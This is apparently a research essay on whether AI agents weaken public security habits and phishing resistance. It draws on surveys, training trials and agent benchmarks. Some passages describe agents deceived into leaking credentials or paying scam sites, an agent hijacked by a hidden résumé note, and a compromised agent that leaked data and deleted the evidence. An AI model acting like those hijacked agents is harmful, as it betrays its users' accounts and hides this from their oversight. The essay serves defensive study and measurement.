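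The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied this idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that the industry relies more and more on the output of language models, especially in agents, despite repeated demonstrations of prompt injection. Willison (2025) recommended the essay in December and worried that no one would care about prompt injection until it caused headline-grabbing economic harm. Both writers compare AI companies with NASA, which launched *Challenger*.

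The comparison suits companies better than it suits the public. NASA had written standards and formal reviews, and many of the same people saw the damage from one flight to the next. A company that deploys agents can have all of these, but the public has no formal process for deciding that sharing passwords is now acceptable. NASA's engineers also had to explain away damaged seals, whereas someone whose agent ignores a malicious instruction will usually never know the instruction was there.

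Individual behavior has a simpler explanation, which is that rare risks are hard to learn about from experience. Suppose that one agent task in 10,000 ends in a serious loss, and that a person gives an agent 500 tasks a year. The chance of a year without any loss is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. A year without a loss is therefore almost no evidence that the agent is safe, since it is nearly as likely with this agent as with a perfectly safe one. But to most people, handing over access 500 times without a problem would probably feel like good evidence.

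The public as a whole would see many more losses. If 8% of US adults, or about 21 million people, used agents at that rate, they would suffer about a million losses a year. Those losses would produce many alarming stories if victims noticed them and connected them with the agent. Whether a risky practice comes to seem normal may depend largely on whether people can tell what caused the harm.

A different kind of normalization may be happening with ordinary online crime. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17% of US adults had lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam. According to the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US nonprofit, the share of people who believe losing money online is unavoidable rose from 25% in 2022 to 31% in 2025. People seem to be getting used to a harm that happens often, which is close to the opposite of Vaughan's account.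 Someone who expects to lose money anyway has less reason to be careful about who gets their password.

### How much a change could grow

Suppose some share of the public would give a password to any software that asked for it, and agents directly raise that share by *d* percentage points. People then respond to each other, and for every point the share rises, each person becomes *m* points more likely to hand over a password.

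If *d* is 2 and *m* is 0.3, the direct effect is 2 points. People notice and add 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, then respond to that with another 0.18, and so on. The total is

d + md + m²d + … = d / (1 − m) = 2 / 0.7 ≈ 2.9 points

If 8% of adults use agents, a direct effect of 2 points on the whole public means that users themselves must change by 25 points, which is a lot. The non-users' change is *m* times the total:

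| *m* | Total change in the public | Change among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.3 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 10 points | 8 points |

Unless people copy each other quite strongly, non-users change much less than users do. They might still account for a good part of the total change, because there are so many of them. At *m* = 0.3, they account for a little over a quarter.

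The model assumes that everyone responds to the average behavior of the whole public, sees that behavior accurately, and responds equally strongly whether a practice is rare or common. It also assumes that *m* is below 1 and that no event, such as a widely reported theft, counteracts the change. But people respond mostly to those they know, so someone would change more than the table suggests if their friends all use agents, and less if their friends don't.

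Nobody has measured *m* for password sharing. The Facebook experiment can't supply it, because it varied what people were told about their friends, not what the friends did. The bank game gives a very rough estimate. When all six bots switched provider, one at a time, about 11 percentage points more players ended up with the bots' provider than in the group without signals. A 100-point change among peers moved players by about 11 points, so *m* would be about 0.11. For leaving the best provider, the more relevant outcome, the difference was only 2.5 points, so *m* would be about 0.03. Real friends are probably more persuasive than six strangers in a game, but these numbers don't suggest a large multiplier. If Das is right about two-factor login, *m* can even be negative while a behavior is rare, in which case people's responses to each other would shrink the direct effect.

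A small push could have a much larger effect if people have thresholds, meaning that they join in only once enough others have. Imagine 100 people deciding whether to give an agent their bank password:

- 10 will do it whatever others do.
- 5 will do it once at least 10 people have.
- 30 will do it once at least 20 people have.
- 55 will do it only if more than half have.

The first 10 people to share bank passwords bring in the next 5, and the spread stops at 15. Now suppose an unusually good product persuades four of the most reluctant people to share theirs regardless of how many others do. The total rises to 19 and stops again. If the product persuades five, the total reaches 20, which brings in the group of 30. Half the population then shares bank passwords, 31 more people than if the product had persuaded only four.

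It would also be hard to undo. If those five people changed their minds, 45 others would still be sharing their passwords, which is more than enough for the group of 30 to keep sharing theirs. This kind of jump requires many people to have similar thresholds, and the change is more gradual when thresholds are spread out more evenly. Das found that friends' influence turned positive only once many of them used two-factor login, which hints that thresholds exist for some security behaviors, but nobody knows where they lie for sharing credentials with agents.

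### Whether the public has become less careful

People have become more careful in several respects over the past decade. Pew Research Center (2017) found that 52% of US online adults had used two-factor login. In 2024, Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025, *Replication*) surveyed 990 Americans without security expertise. Of these, 93% said they used two-factor login on at least one account, 39% said they used passkeys, and 77% said they never entered passwords on sites linked from emails. More people named being careful with links as one of their main ways to stay safe than in similar surveys from 2014 and 2018. Those earlier surveys recruited people through a different website and had much younger samples, so some of the change may come from who answered.

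Password managers have spread more slowly. According to Pew figures quoted in *Password Trends*, a post on 1Password's forum, the share of Americans using one rose from 20% in 2019 to 32% in 2023. A commercial survey, *2024 Password Manager Industry Report and Statistics* (2024), found a share of 34% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. Among Ortloff and colleagues' respondents, 44% used no password manager.

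Another set of surveys appears to show a sharp decline in security habits. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025*, produced with the National Cybersecurity Alliance, draws on responses from more than 24,000 adults, according to Help Net Security's *5 years of shifting cybersecurity behavior*. It puts regular use of multi-factor login, which includes two-factor login, at 94% in 2022 and 53% in 2025. Over the five years, the share of people who always check messages for signs of phishing fell from 51% to 36%, and the share who always install updates immediately fell from 44% to 31%.

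The fall in multi-factor login is probably much smaller than it looks. CybSafe also reports that only 52% of people had heard of it in 2021, rising to 77% in 2025. The 94% figure for regular use in 2022 presumably covers only people who already knew about it or had set it up, since it is very unlikely that 94% of everyone was using it regularly. As more people hear of a security tool, less committed people join the group who know about it, and the rate of use within that group falls even if nobody stops. If both usage figures cover people who had heard of multi-factor login, and awareness in 2022 was still about 52%, regular use fell from about 49% of everyone to about 41%.

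In the newest survey in the series, CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2026–2027* (2026), only 7% of people said they knew how to use multi-factor login but had stopped, which also makes a collapse in its use unlikely.

The declines in checking for phishing and installing updates are harder to dismiss. Some people may have stopped installing updates because their devices now do it automatically, and email filters may have made checking seem less necessary. The mix of countries surveyed may also have contributed. The 2025 survey covered seven, including India, Brazil and Mexico, according to the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *STUDY* (2025). AI agents can't have caused much of a decline that began in 2021, because the public got browser agents only in 2025.

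None of these trends measures norms directly. Two-factor login has spread partly because services require it, which can happen without any change in what people believe. Albany CEO's *Survey Finds 2 in 3 Americans Still Use Predictable Password Patterns* (2026) reports on a December 2025 survey of 1,500 US adults for PasswordManager.com, in which 43% said they turned it on whenever they could and another 43% only when they had to. Two thirds had a positive view of it. Fewer than 10% of Google account holders had enrolled by early 2018, when it was optional, according to the review by Das and colleagues. Requirements may have led people to use two-factor login when persuasion had not, and they would keep working even if norms weakened.

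The surveys of AI use have the same limitation. In the 2025 survey of seven countries, 43% said they gave AI tools sensitive workplace information without their employer's knowledge, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*. Most employers would presumably object, and some workers may keep quiet because they expect disapproval. In that case, the behavior has become common while the norm against it survives. Others may never have thought to mention it. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people whether it is acceptable to give an AI agent a password, a one-time code or an open account, so it isn't known whether the same gap between behavior and norm exists for credentials.

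## Whether agents make people easier or harder to phish

Even if agents make people less careful, phishing losses will rise only to the extent that people's caution was preventing them. Agents also change who has to spot the scam. If an agent reads someone's email, the person may never see a fake invoice, and the outcome then depends on whether the agent pays it.

### How much carefulness protects people

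For years, employers have tried to make their staff more careful, often by sending simulated phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of this method with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, from a set of ten. About a fifth were in a control group and saw only an error page if they clicked. The rest saw one of four kinds of training.

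Training lowered the share of employees who clicked on the link by an average of 1.7 percentage points across the ten emails. Just under 14% of the control group clicked, compared with about 12% of trained employees. In the researchers' statistical model, trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower.

The choice of email mattered far more. A message about Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. If all employees had been equally likely to click on any given email, about 64% would have done so. The clicks were therefore spread quite widely, not concentrated among a few unusually careless people.

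Phishing training can backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months while their company sent them simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as submitting their password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions over the study, compared with 2,155 in the half that got no training.

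One explanation, suggested by a questionnaire, is that the training page gave people a false sense of security. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just blocked a real attack. An agent that tells its user it has checked a page for scams could have the same effect.

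The San Diego trial had a similar result for training pages that people only had to read. Each additional page an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing later. But employees could complete several pages only if they kept clicking on phishing emails, so those who completed more may just have been more susceptible already.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), from the same group in Zurich, later tested 4,554 employees with three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to find out which part of the training helps. A simple warning about consequences worked as well as the training material, which employees rarely read. The researchers conclude that training works as a reminder, and that people fall for phishing mainly because they aren't paying attention, rather than because they don't know what to look for.

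If agents wear down people's vigilance, the usual training probably won't restore it, because people who have stopped paying attention mostly know the rules already. Better training might do more. At UC San Diego Health, employees finished only 24% of training sessions, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Of those assigned interactive lessons, employees who had finished one had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test, although people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

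The San Diego results also suggest that vigilance protects people less than one might assume. Failure rates in the same workforce ranged from 2% to 31% depending on the email, so a person's general level of care can't be the main thing that decides whether they click. If so, an agent that made people a bit less careful would add only a little to phishing losses. But training barely changed how careful people were, so the trial can't show what a larger change would do. In the 2019 experiment by Vance and colleagues, dismissing a few harmless boxes changed how people answered a location request far more than any of the San Diego lessons changed clicking.

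More direct evidence on habits comes from 19,341 employees of a large research university, which ran 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of having clicked from lasting differences between people, such as having a high-pressure job. They estimate that clicking once raised the chance of clicking the next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, so habit could explain a small part of the 11-point gap or most of it. Everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so the estimate includes any effect of the lesson.

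The effect was stronger when two successive emails used similar cues. This fits the idea that habits carry over more between similar requests. The 2019 experiment supported that idea only weakly.

Clicking a link is also only the first step. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the emails in the university's campaigns, but submitted credentials only 3.0% of the time in the campaigns that asked for them. Many people who click evidently stop when they see the login form. An agent that regularly asks people to fill in login forms seems more likely to weaken their caution at that second step, which the San Diego trial didn't measure.

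### When the agent meets the attacker

A model doesn't get bored, so it can examine the thousandth web address of the day as closely as the first, but it might not do so in the middle of a task.

In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models invented passwords and personal details for 15 fictional services, then counted how often each model submitted them to a fake site. They paired the phishing cases with genuine ones so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. In one setting, the user supplied a link and told the agent to sign in. In the other, the agent was only supposed to sort an inbox containing one phishing or genuine message among unrelated emails.

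| Model | Told to sign in: leaked to a fake site | Told to sign in: failed to act on a genuine request | Sorting an inbox: leaked to a fake site | Sorting an inbox: failed to act on a genuine request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
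| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The seventh model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, did worst when told to sign in, leaking in 76.7% of cases.

These leak rates cover only cases where the user has already accepted the link by telling the agent to sign in. Opus 4.8's rate of 31.2% therefore means that it stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that had got past the user. That is a big improvement for someone who would otherwise have typed in the password themselves. The danger is that people may start handing links to an agent without looking at them. For example, someone who would fall for 10% of phishing links on their own would be worse off if they handed more than about 32% of them to Opus 4.8, even if they ignored the rest.

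Leaks were much rarer when the agent was only sorting an inbox, but mostly because the models did less of everything. Opus 4.8 scored 54.9% on a combined measure of catching fakes and acting on genuine requests, where guessing would score 50%. Ahmed and colleagues count every genuine request the agent didn't act on as a failure. That seems harsh, since the user had never asked it to sign in to anything, and many people wouldn't want an agent told to sort their email to start entering passwords.

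Giving the models each service's official web address and telling them to check it reduced leaks. It also increased the share of genuine tasks that five of the seven models completed when told to sign in. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%. Login tools that automatically check the address make this decision instead of the model. An address check wouldn't prevent every leak, because the models did worst when the address was right but the connection was unencrypted. Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of those cases, and these leaks made up more than a third of its total when it was told to sign in.

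Some phishing emails concern a real bill or account problem, which the user still has to resolve after ignoring the email. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents could avoid the bad link and sign in at the genuine site instead. The models' success rates ranged from 0% to 27.7%. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but never completed the task, so an agent like it would keep users safe but leave them to handle the difficult requests themselves.

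Tests of newer models have had better results, though on different tasks. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites, including fake shops and investment schemes, and gave agents ordinary tasks on them. In results published in November, six models completed the harmful action, such as a payment, on 11% to 35% of the scam sites. They also completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites, so they weren't simply refusing to act. Agents were more likely to make payments than to disclose credentials. Some noted that a site looked suspicious but continued anyway, sometimes treating the user's original request as permission to accept any terms the site added.

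GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate, at 11%, but it leaked credentials in half of CredLeakBench's sign-in cases. An agent's failure rate depends so much on the task that a single figure for how easily agents get phished would mean little. Both teams also tested models in a simple research setup, while a consumer product may add safeguards, such as the second model that checks sign-in requests in ChatGPT's cloud browser.

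The failure rate also depends on how hard attackers try. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found that six email agents safely handled every phishing email from old public collections, which the models may well have seen in training. The researchers then tested nine other models on new emails tailored to get past agents. Four of the nine recognized fewer than 10% of the emails as phishing and complied with more than 45%. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the original six, recognized every tailored email in the main comparison and complied with none. The samples were small, but the differences between models are too large to be mostly due to chance.

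Attackers adapt to both people and agents, but one who finds a method that works on a popular agent can use it against all of that agent's users at once, and can practice privately on the same model beforehand. The employees in the San Diego trial failed on different emails in different months, which gives an organization more chances for somebody to notice an attack and report it. In the 15-month study, about 10% of employees' reports of a simulated phishing email arrived within five minutes of its delivery.

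Some attacks work only on agents. In work presented in April 2026, a University of Washington team studied seven AI browsers and found that four opened ways around a basic protection that stops one website from reading another's data. In ChatGPT Atlas, the team got one website to steal information from another. David Kohlbrenner, who worked on the study, said that agents are "still open to attacks that human users wouldn't fall for". The products may have changed since. A fair comparison with people has to count these attacks among the agent's failures, but the phishing benchmarks mostly leave them out.

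### Whether users would notice a compromised agent

If an attacker deceives an agent, the user might still catch the mistake. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 303 people on a platform called HAT-Lab. Each person did three realistic tasks with the help of an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, the agent leaked private information by email and then deleted the evidence.

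Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", which the researchers counted as perceiving the attack. Only 2.7% also correctly described what had gone wrong. The others who answered "yes" or "unsure" had at most a vague feeling that something was off, which might not be enough to make them stop the agent or change a password.

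Even 8.6% could be too high. Every participant worked with a compromised agent, so the study can't show how many would have said they were unsure even if their agent had worked properly. On the other hand, some of the attacks left very little to notice. The paper also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks.

Alerts that interrupted the user when the agent's output looked suspicious did better. With these, 25.0% of people noticed something and 17.2% identified the attack. The paper gives inconsistent numbers for how many people saw each type of warning, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. An alert also helps only if the software can detect that something is suspicious, which is difficult because the agent has been fooled.

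Li and colleagues argue that technical experts are more susceptible than other people. In the disclaimer group, 6.8% of 69 experts noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of 114 others. Those percentages represent about five and eleven people, so chance could easily explain the difference. It is safer to conclude that expertise didn't help much, which matches how poorly the professional testers did with Claude Code's permission prompts.

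### AI that checks for scams

AI may help people most when it checks websites for them rather than acting on their behalf. Wu and colleagues also asked their six models whether each website was legitimate or a scam. The models identified 88% to 100% of the scam sites, including many that had deceived them during a task, and misclassified 0% to 9% of the legitimate sites as scams.

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) gives an example of this gap between recognizing a scam and avoiding it. Claude Opus 4.6 entered a user's real password on a fake login page, then warned the user that the page might be phishing. People also tend to fall for phishing through inattention more than ignorance, but models seem much easier to remind. After 1Password added about 1,200 words of general security advice to the models' instructions, their safety scores rose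 from a range of 35% to 92% to between 95% and 99%. The company wrote both the advice and the test, which may have inflated the improvement. Still, a model processes its instructions every time, whereas most hospital employees closed the training page within seconds.

The usefulness of a scam check depends on when people ask for one. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8 Flash flagged 99% of scam sites, but also 2% of legitimate ones (one of 53). Suppose 1% of the sites a person visits are scams. If the model checked every site, only a third of its warnings would be correct, and the person might learn to ignore them. If the person asked only about sites that already seemed suspicious, and half of those were scams, 98% of the warnings would be correct. But then the check wouldn't catch scams that never aroused suspicion, which presumably do the most harm.

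Automatic warnings avoid that problem. In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues added a warning to some of the simulated phishing emails. Employees who saw no warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw short warnings and 893 for those who saw detailed ones. These are totals, but the difference per person was also large and statistically significant. Explaining why an email looked suspicious added no clear benefit over a short warning. The researchers knew which emails were phishing, whereas a real filter would miss some and put warnings on some harmless messages.

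Browsers also show phishing warnings automatically, and Akhawe and Felt found that people mostly obey them. But Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing websites, and takes 4.5 days on average to do it, according to research that Wu and colleagues cite. A model that could identify phishing sites on their first day would catch many that Safe Browsing misses or flags late.

Evidence on other tools is thinner. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes EmailKnight, an AI email checker that flagged every phishing email in a test. Its developers ran the test and generated the emails themselves. Some Android phones warn of suspected scams during calls or in text messages, but independent measurements of how many scams they catch are hard to find.

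Tools like these could protect people who never use an agent, because an email provider or phone maker can turn them on for all its users. They also don't require users to do anything that security advice warns against. If AI makes the public harder to phish, these tools seem a likelier reason than agents that log in to people's accounts.

### Skills that people stop using

People who rely on AI to spot scams may get worse at spotting them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of an existing skill through disuse. Each decision to let the AI handle a task can be reasonable, even though together these decisions erode the skill. The suggested remedy, simple in principle, is to bring back the practice that the AI replaced.

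The closest experiment concerns fake news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news items as real or fake over a month, with and without help from a chatbot that argued with them when they were wrong. Their accuracy was 21% higher with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15.3% from where it started.

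That result is worrying because checking a headline with a chatbot is very similar to checking an email with one. But all 67 people used the chatbot, so boredom by the fourth week could partly explain the decline. Each session also included only a few items, so accuracy is hard to measure precisely.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't prove that the help caused the decline. Later performance was more closely linked to how much independent reasoning people kept doing while they had the AI than to how often they asked for help. A scam checker that had users guess before it gave its answer might therefore preserve more skill, though many people would find it annoying.

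People may have less skill to lose with phishing than with news or puzzles. If most victims already know the warning signs but weren't paying attention, forgetting the signs would change little. But the 2024 Zurich study also found that the useful part of training is the periodic reminder that phishing exists. Someone whose agent quietly removes nearly every phishing email gets fewer such reminders, and may be less alert to attacks the agent doesn't cover, such as phone calls. No study appears to have followed people who hand their email to an agent to see whether this happens.

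### Combining the effects

A simple formula shows how these effects trade off for one person:

risk = (1 − s) × h + s × a

Here s is the share of phishing attempts the agent handles, h is the chance that the person falls for an attempt that reaches them, and a is the chance that the agent falls for one it handles.

Suppose that people start with a 10% chance of falling for each attempt. That is realistic for clicking on simulated emails. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, for instance, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on phishing emails written by chatbots. Now suppose that using an agent makes people less careful and raises h to 12%. If the agent handles half of the attempts and falls for 5% of them, the risk is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 5% = 8.5%, which is better than before. If the agent falls for 20%, the risk is 16%, which is much worse. Other values for the agent's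 share give:

| Share handled by the agent | Agent never fails | Agent fails 5% of the time | Agent fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| 25% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 5.7% | 19.2% |

People who use an agent only a little are the least likely to benefit. If the agent handles less than a sixth of the attempts, even a perfect one can't make up for the rise in h from 10% to 12%. Someone who uses an agent to book the occasional trip but reads all their own email and texts might become less careful while getting almost no protection from the agent.

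When the agent handles half of the attempts, the person is better off only if the agent fails less than 8% of the time. The two Claude models were well below that rate when sorting CredLeakBench's inbox, while all six models in ScamWorld were above it. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the human rates come from different messages, and the San Diego trial showed that changing the message can multiply the human rate by 17. A fair test would give people and agents the same messages.

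The formula also treats h, a person's chance of falling for an attempt they face themselves, as fixed, but people might lose more skill as the agent does more. Suppose h rises from 12% to 20% for someone whose agent handles 90% of attempts and fails on 5% of those. Their total risk rises from 5.7% to 6.5%. The loss of skill has a small effect as long as the agent keeps working and handles nearly every attempt. It would matter much more if the person stopped using the agent, because they would then have a 20% chance of falling for each attempt.

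Users could lower the risk by catching some of the agent's mistakes. In HAT-Lab, 8.6% of users noticed anything odd with only a disclaimer, and 25% did with interrupting alerts. If users stopped the agent's mistakes at those rates, the 16% risk in the earlier example would fall to about 15.1% and 13.5%, respectively. Both figures are optimistic, because users who notice something odd may not stop it in time. A failure by the agent may also do more harm than one by the person if the agent is signed in to several accounts and can act in all of them within minutes.

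For people who don't use an agent, s is zero and only h matters. Suppose that 8% of adults use agents and that their risk falls from 10% to 8.5%. If looser norms raised everyone else's risk from 10% to 10.13%, the average risk across all adults would stay at about 10%. Scam warnings in email, browsers and phones could lower h for people who don't use agents, and a similarly small reduction would be enough to cancel out the harm.

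## How a deployer could measure the effect

To find out whether its agent does more harm than good, a deployer would have to compare how the public handles security requests with the product on the market to how the same people would handle them over the same period without it. Nobody can observe both, so every method uses one group of people to estimate what would have happened to another. The methods differ mainly in how good that estimate is.

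For any one outcome, such as the share of people who would type a password into a fake page, the effect on the public has two parts:

effect on the public = u × (effect on users) + (1 − u) × (effect on everyone else)

where u is the share of people who use the agent. Suppose that 8% use it, that it makes them 2 percentage points more likely to type in the password, and that it makes everyone else 0.1 points more likely. Users then add 0.16 points to the national rate, and everyone else adds 0.09. A study that looked only at users would miss more than a third of the effect.

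The measured effect also depends on what the agent is compared with. If one company withdrew its agent, many of its customers would switch to a competitor's, so that company's effect could be close to zero even if agents in general did a lot of harm. Comparing the agent with no agent is more informative for the public, but it requires people who don't use one yet.

### Why logs and simple comparisons aren't enough

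A company's logs record only what users do inside its product. A rise in the approval rate, like the one Anthropic reported for Claude Code between March and August 2026, could come from less attentive users, a better agent or a different mix of users. The logs also don't show how those users answer a text from their bank, or anything about people who don't use Claude Code.

Comparing users with non-users can mislead because the two groups differed before the agent arrived. Suppose that 10% of non-users fall for a test message, but only 6% of users would have done so without the agent because they are more confident with technology. If the agent raises the users' rate to 8%, they still look safer than non-users, and the comparison misses the 2-point increase the agent caused.

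Researchers have faced this difficulty with older products. A study listed in CPS-VO's bibliography asked whether people take more risks online when they have antivirus software, as some drivers may speed up when they wear a seatbelt. The researchers observed over 200 people and surveyed 249. They found hints of such an effect and called for larger samples. Larger samples would make the comparison more precise, but people who install antivirus software would still differ from people who don't.

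### What 192,840 phishing tests could show

Better statistics can correct for some of these differences, but the result may depend heavily on the method. Hydari and colleagues had 192,840 records from a university's simulated phishing campaigns, each showing how one employee responded to one email. They used five methods to estimate how much clicking on one email changed the chance of clicking on the next:

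| Method | What it adjusts for | Estimated change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each person with their own average | Lasting differences between people, but with a known bias | –8.8 |
| Simple model | Neither lasting differences nor personal history | +11.6 |
| Model of lasting differences | Lasting differences between people | +1.4 |
| Weighting by history | Earlier clicks, reports and time between tests | +9.8 |
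| Weighting and a model of lasting differences | Both | +7.1 |

The negative estimate is an artifact of having only about ten emails per employee. A click on one email noticeably raises a person's average, which makes their other results look low by comparison. An analyst who knew only this method would have concluded that clicking and then seeing the lesson made people much safer.

Hydari and colleagues say that lasting differences between people may explain 85–90% of the apparent persistence in the simple model, but that calculation uses their lower limit of 1.4 points. With their primary estimate of 7.1 points, the share would be about 39%. Nobody can tell from the records which estimate is closer to the truth, because both depend on assumptions about unmeasured traits.

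The lessons are another example. After an ordinary lesson page, a click raised the chance of clicking again by about 6.2 points. When the page used emotional framing or explained the mental shortcut behind the mistake, the increase was only 1.3 points. The better results may be partly due to the emails, because each email came with its own page. Every page of this kind followed an email that played on curiosity, and curiosity emails were followed by less repeat clicking anyway. If the university had chosen the page at random for each person who clicked, a simple comparison would have measured the effect of the page itself.

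A deployer's logs would have the same weaknesses, even with a thousand times as many records. A user's approvals affect what the agent later does and what it asks permission to do, and careful people choose different settings from careless ones.

### What to measure

A deployer needs to measure each step from agent use to public harm separately. If it measured only fraud, for example, it wouldn't know whether a rise came from habits, norms or hijacked agents.

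To measure attention inside the product, the deployer can plant harmless test prompts. An agent that is booking a restaurant might ask to send the user's contact list to an unknown address. If the user allows it, the software sends nothing and explains the test. Anthropic's planted-command experiment was similar, but as Willison noted, every participant had the same experience. A deployer could instead choose at random whether a user sees the test as their 5th prompt or their 50th. The difference between the two groups' responses would show the effect of the prompts in between, as long as the analysis excluded users in both groups who never reached a 50th prompt. The deployer should also track how often people refuse ordinary prompts, because someone who refuses everything would pass every test without paying attention.

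The tests have to be rare, because people who expect a threat every few prompts probably look much harder than ordinary users do. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which about 34% of the commands were threats and players knew it was a test. The players missed a third of the threats. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command without warning, and 86% of them missed it. The two tests also used different commands, which may explain part of the gap.

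Measuring carry-over requires a test outside the product, from a source with no visible connection to the deployer. A research firm could recruit people and, some weeks later, send them a mixture of genuine messages and simulated phishing, which must be the same for all groups. *Cross-National Study on Phishing Resilience* observed how 250 people from five countries responded to phishing websites in a simulated environment, which is safer, though people may be more alert there than at home. The test could also avoid imitating a criminal by having an unfamiliar website request the user's location, as in the 2019 carry-over experiment. Any fake sign-in page should record only that the person pressed the button, and should discard the password before it leaves their device.

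To measure norms, the deployer can ask people what they think others do: "Out of 100 people you know, how many would give an AI agent their bank password?" The deployer should ask separately how many would disapprove of doing so. The survey should include non-users.

The final measure is verified account takeovers and money lost to fraud, which mostly requires records from banks and email providers. The count should include losses to the victim's contacts and allow for better detection. An agent that monitors its user's bank account might detect thefts the user would have missed, so reported fraud could rise while actual fraud fell. Checking a random sample of accounts from each group, including accounts with no reported problem, would help separate changes in detection from changes in actual fraud.

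### How far to trust questionnaires

Questionnaires cost much less than any of these tests. The best-known is the Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS), which has 16 questions about locking devices, choosing passwords, installing updates and staying alert to risks such as suspicious links. *Behavior ever follows intention?* (Egelman, Harbach and Peer, 2016) found that each part of the scale correlated with a matching behavior. For instance, people who scored high on alertness were better at identifying a phishing website.

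A correlation can be real and still too weak to be much use. Sawaya, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior*, tried to predict three behaviors from people's answers. They scored the predictions by how often a model would rank a randomly chosen person who behaves securely above one who doesn't, so guessing would get 50%. They compared SeBIS with a new 20-question scale of their own:

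| Behavior | SeBIS | Longer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping macOS recent enough for security updates | 51.1% | 57.3% |
| Using a separate browser or profile for online studies | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Clearing browsing history | 62.6% | 69.1% |

The models also used people's age, gender, education and income, so the questions alone may have contributed even less. None of the three behaviors involved responding to a request, the behavior that matters most with agents.

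The six-question SA-6 is a shorter alternative that measures attitudes. *A Self-Report Measure of End-User Security Attitudes (SA-6)*, by Faklaris, Dabbish and Hong, checked it against what people said they did, which is a weaker test than checking it against behavior. *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, by Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017), followed 122 people for six weeks and found that only a few self-reported behaviors correlated at all with what people did. Most of those involved a specific action that people took regularly.

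Some errors in self-reports matter less when comparing groups. *Asking for a Friend* (Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared 517,932 logged software updates with the survey responses of 2,092 people to the same update messages. People said they would update within a week, but most real users took a few weeks. If agent users and non-users both exaggerated by the same amount, the difference between them would still be correct. The paper found no consistent relationship between the survey and the logs for details of the messages, such as whether they mentioned a restart. Asking people which of two permission prompts they would read more carefully is therefore unlikely to show which one they actually would.

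Questionnaires are also poorly suited to measuring habituation, because people don't notice it happening. A fall in scores would be a warning, but stable scores would be only weak evidence that habituation hadn't occurred. SeBIS is more useful when given at the start of a trial, so that the deployer can later check whether the agent affected careful and careless people differently.

### Experiments with users

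The easiest experiment is to assign permission designs at random, since software companies already test many product changes this way. New users might get a prompt for every action, standing rules, or automated review, and keep that design for three months. Everyone then takes the same tests outside the product. The deployer should compare people by their assigned design, even if some changed their settings, because people who change settings are unlikely to be typical.

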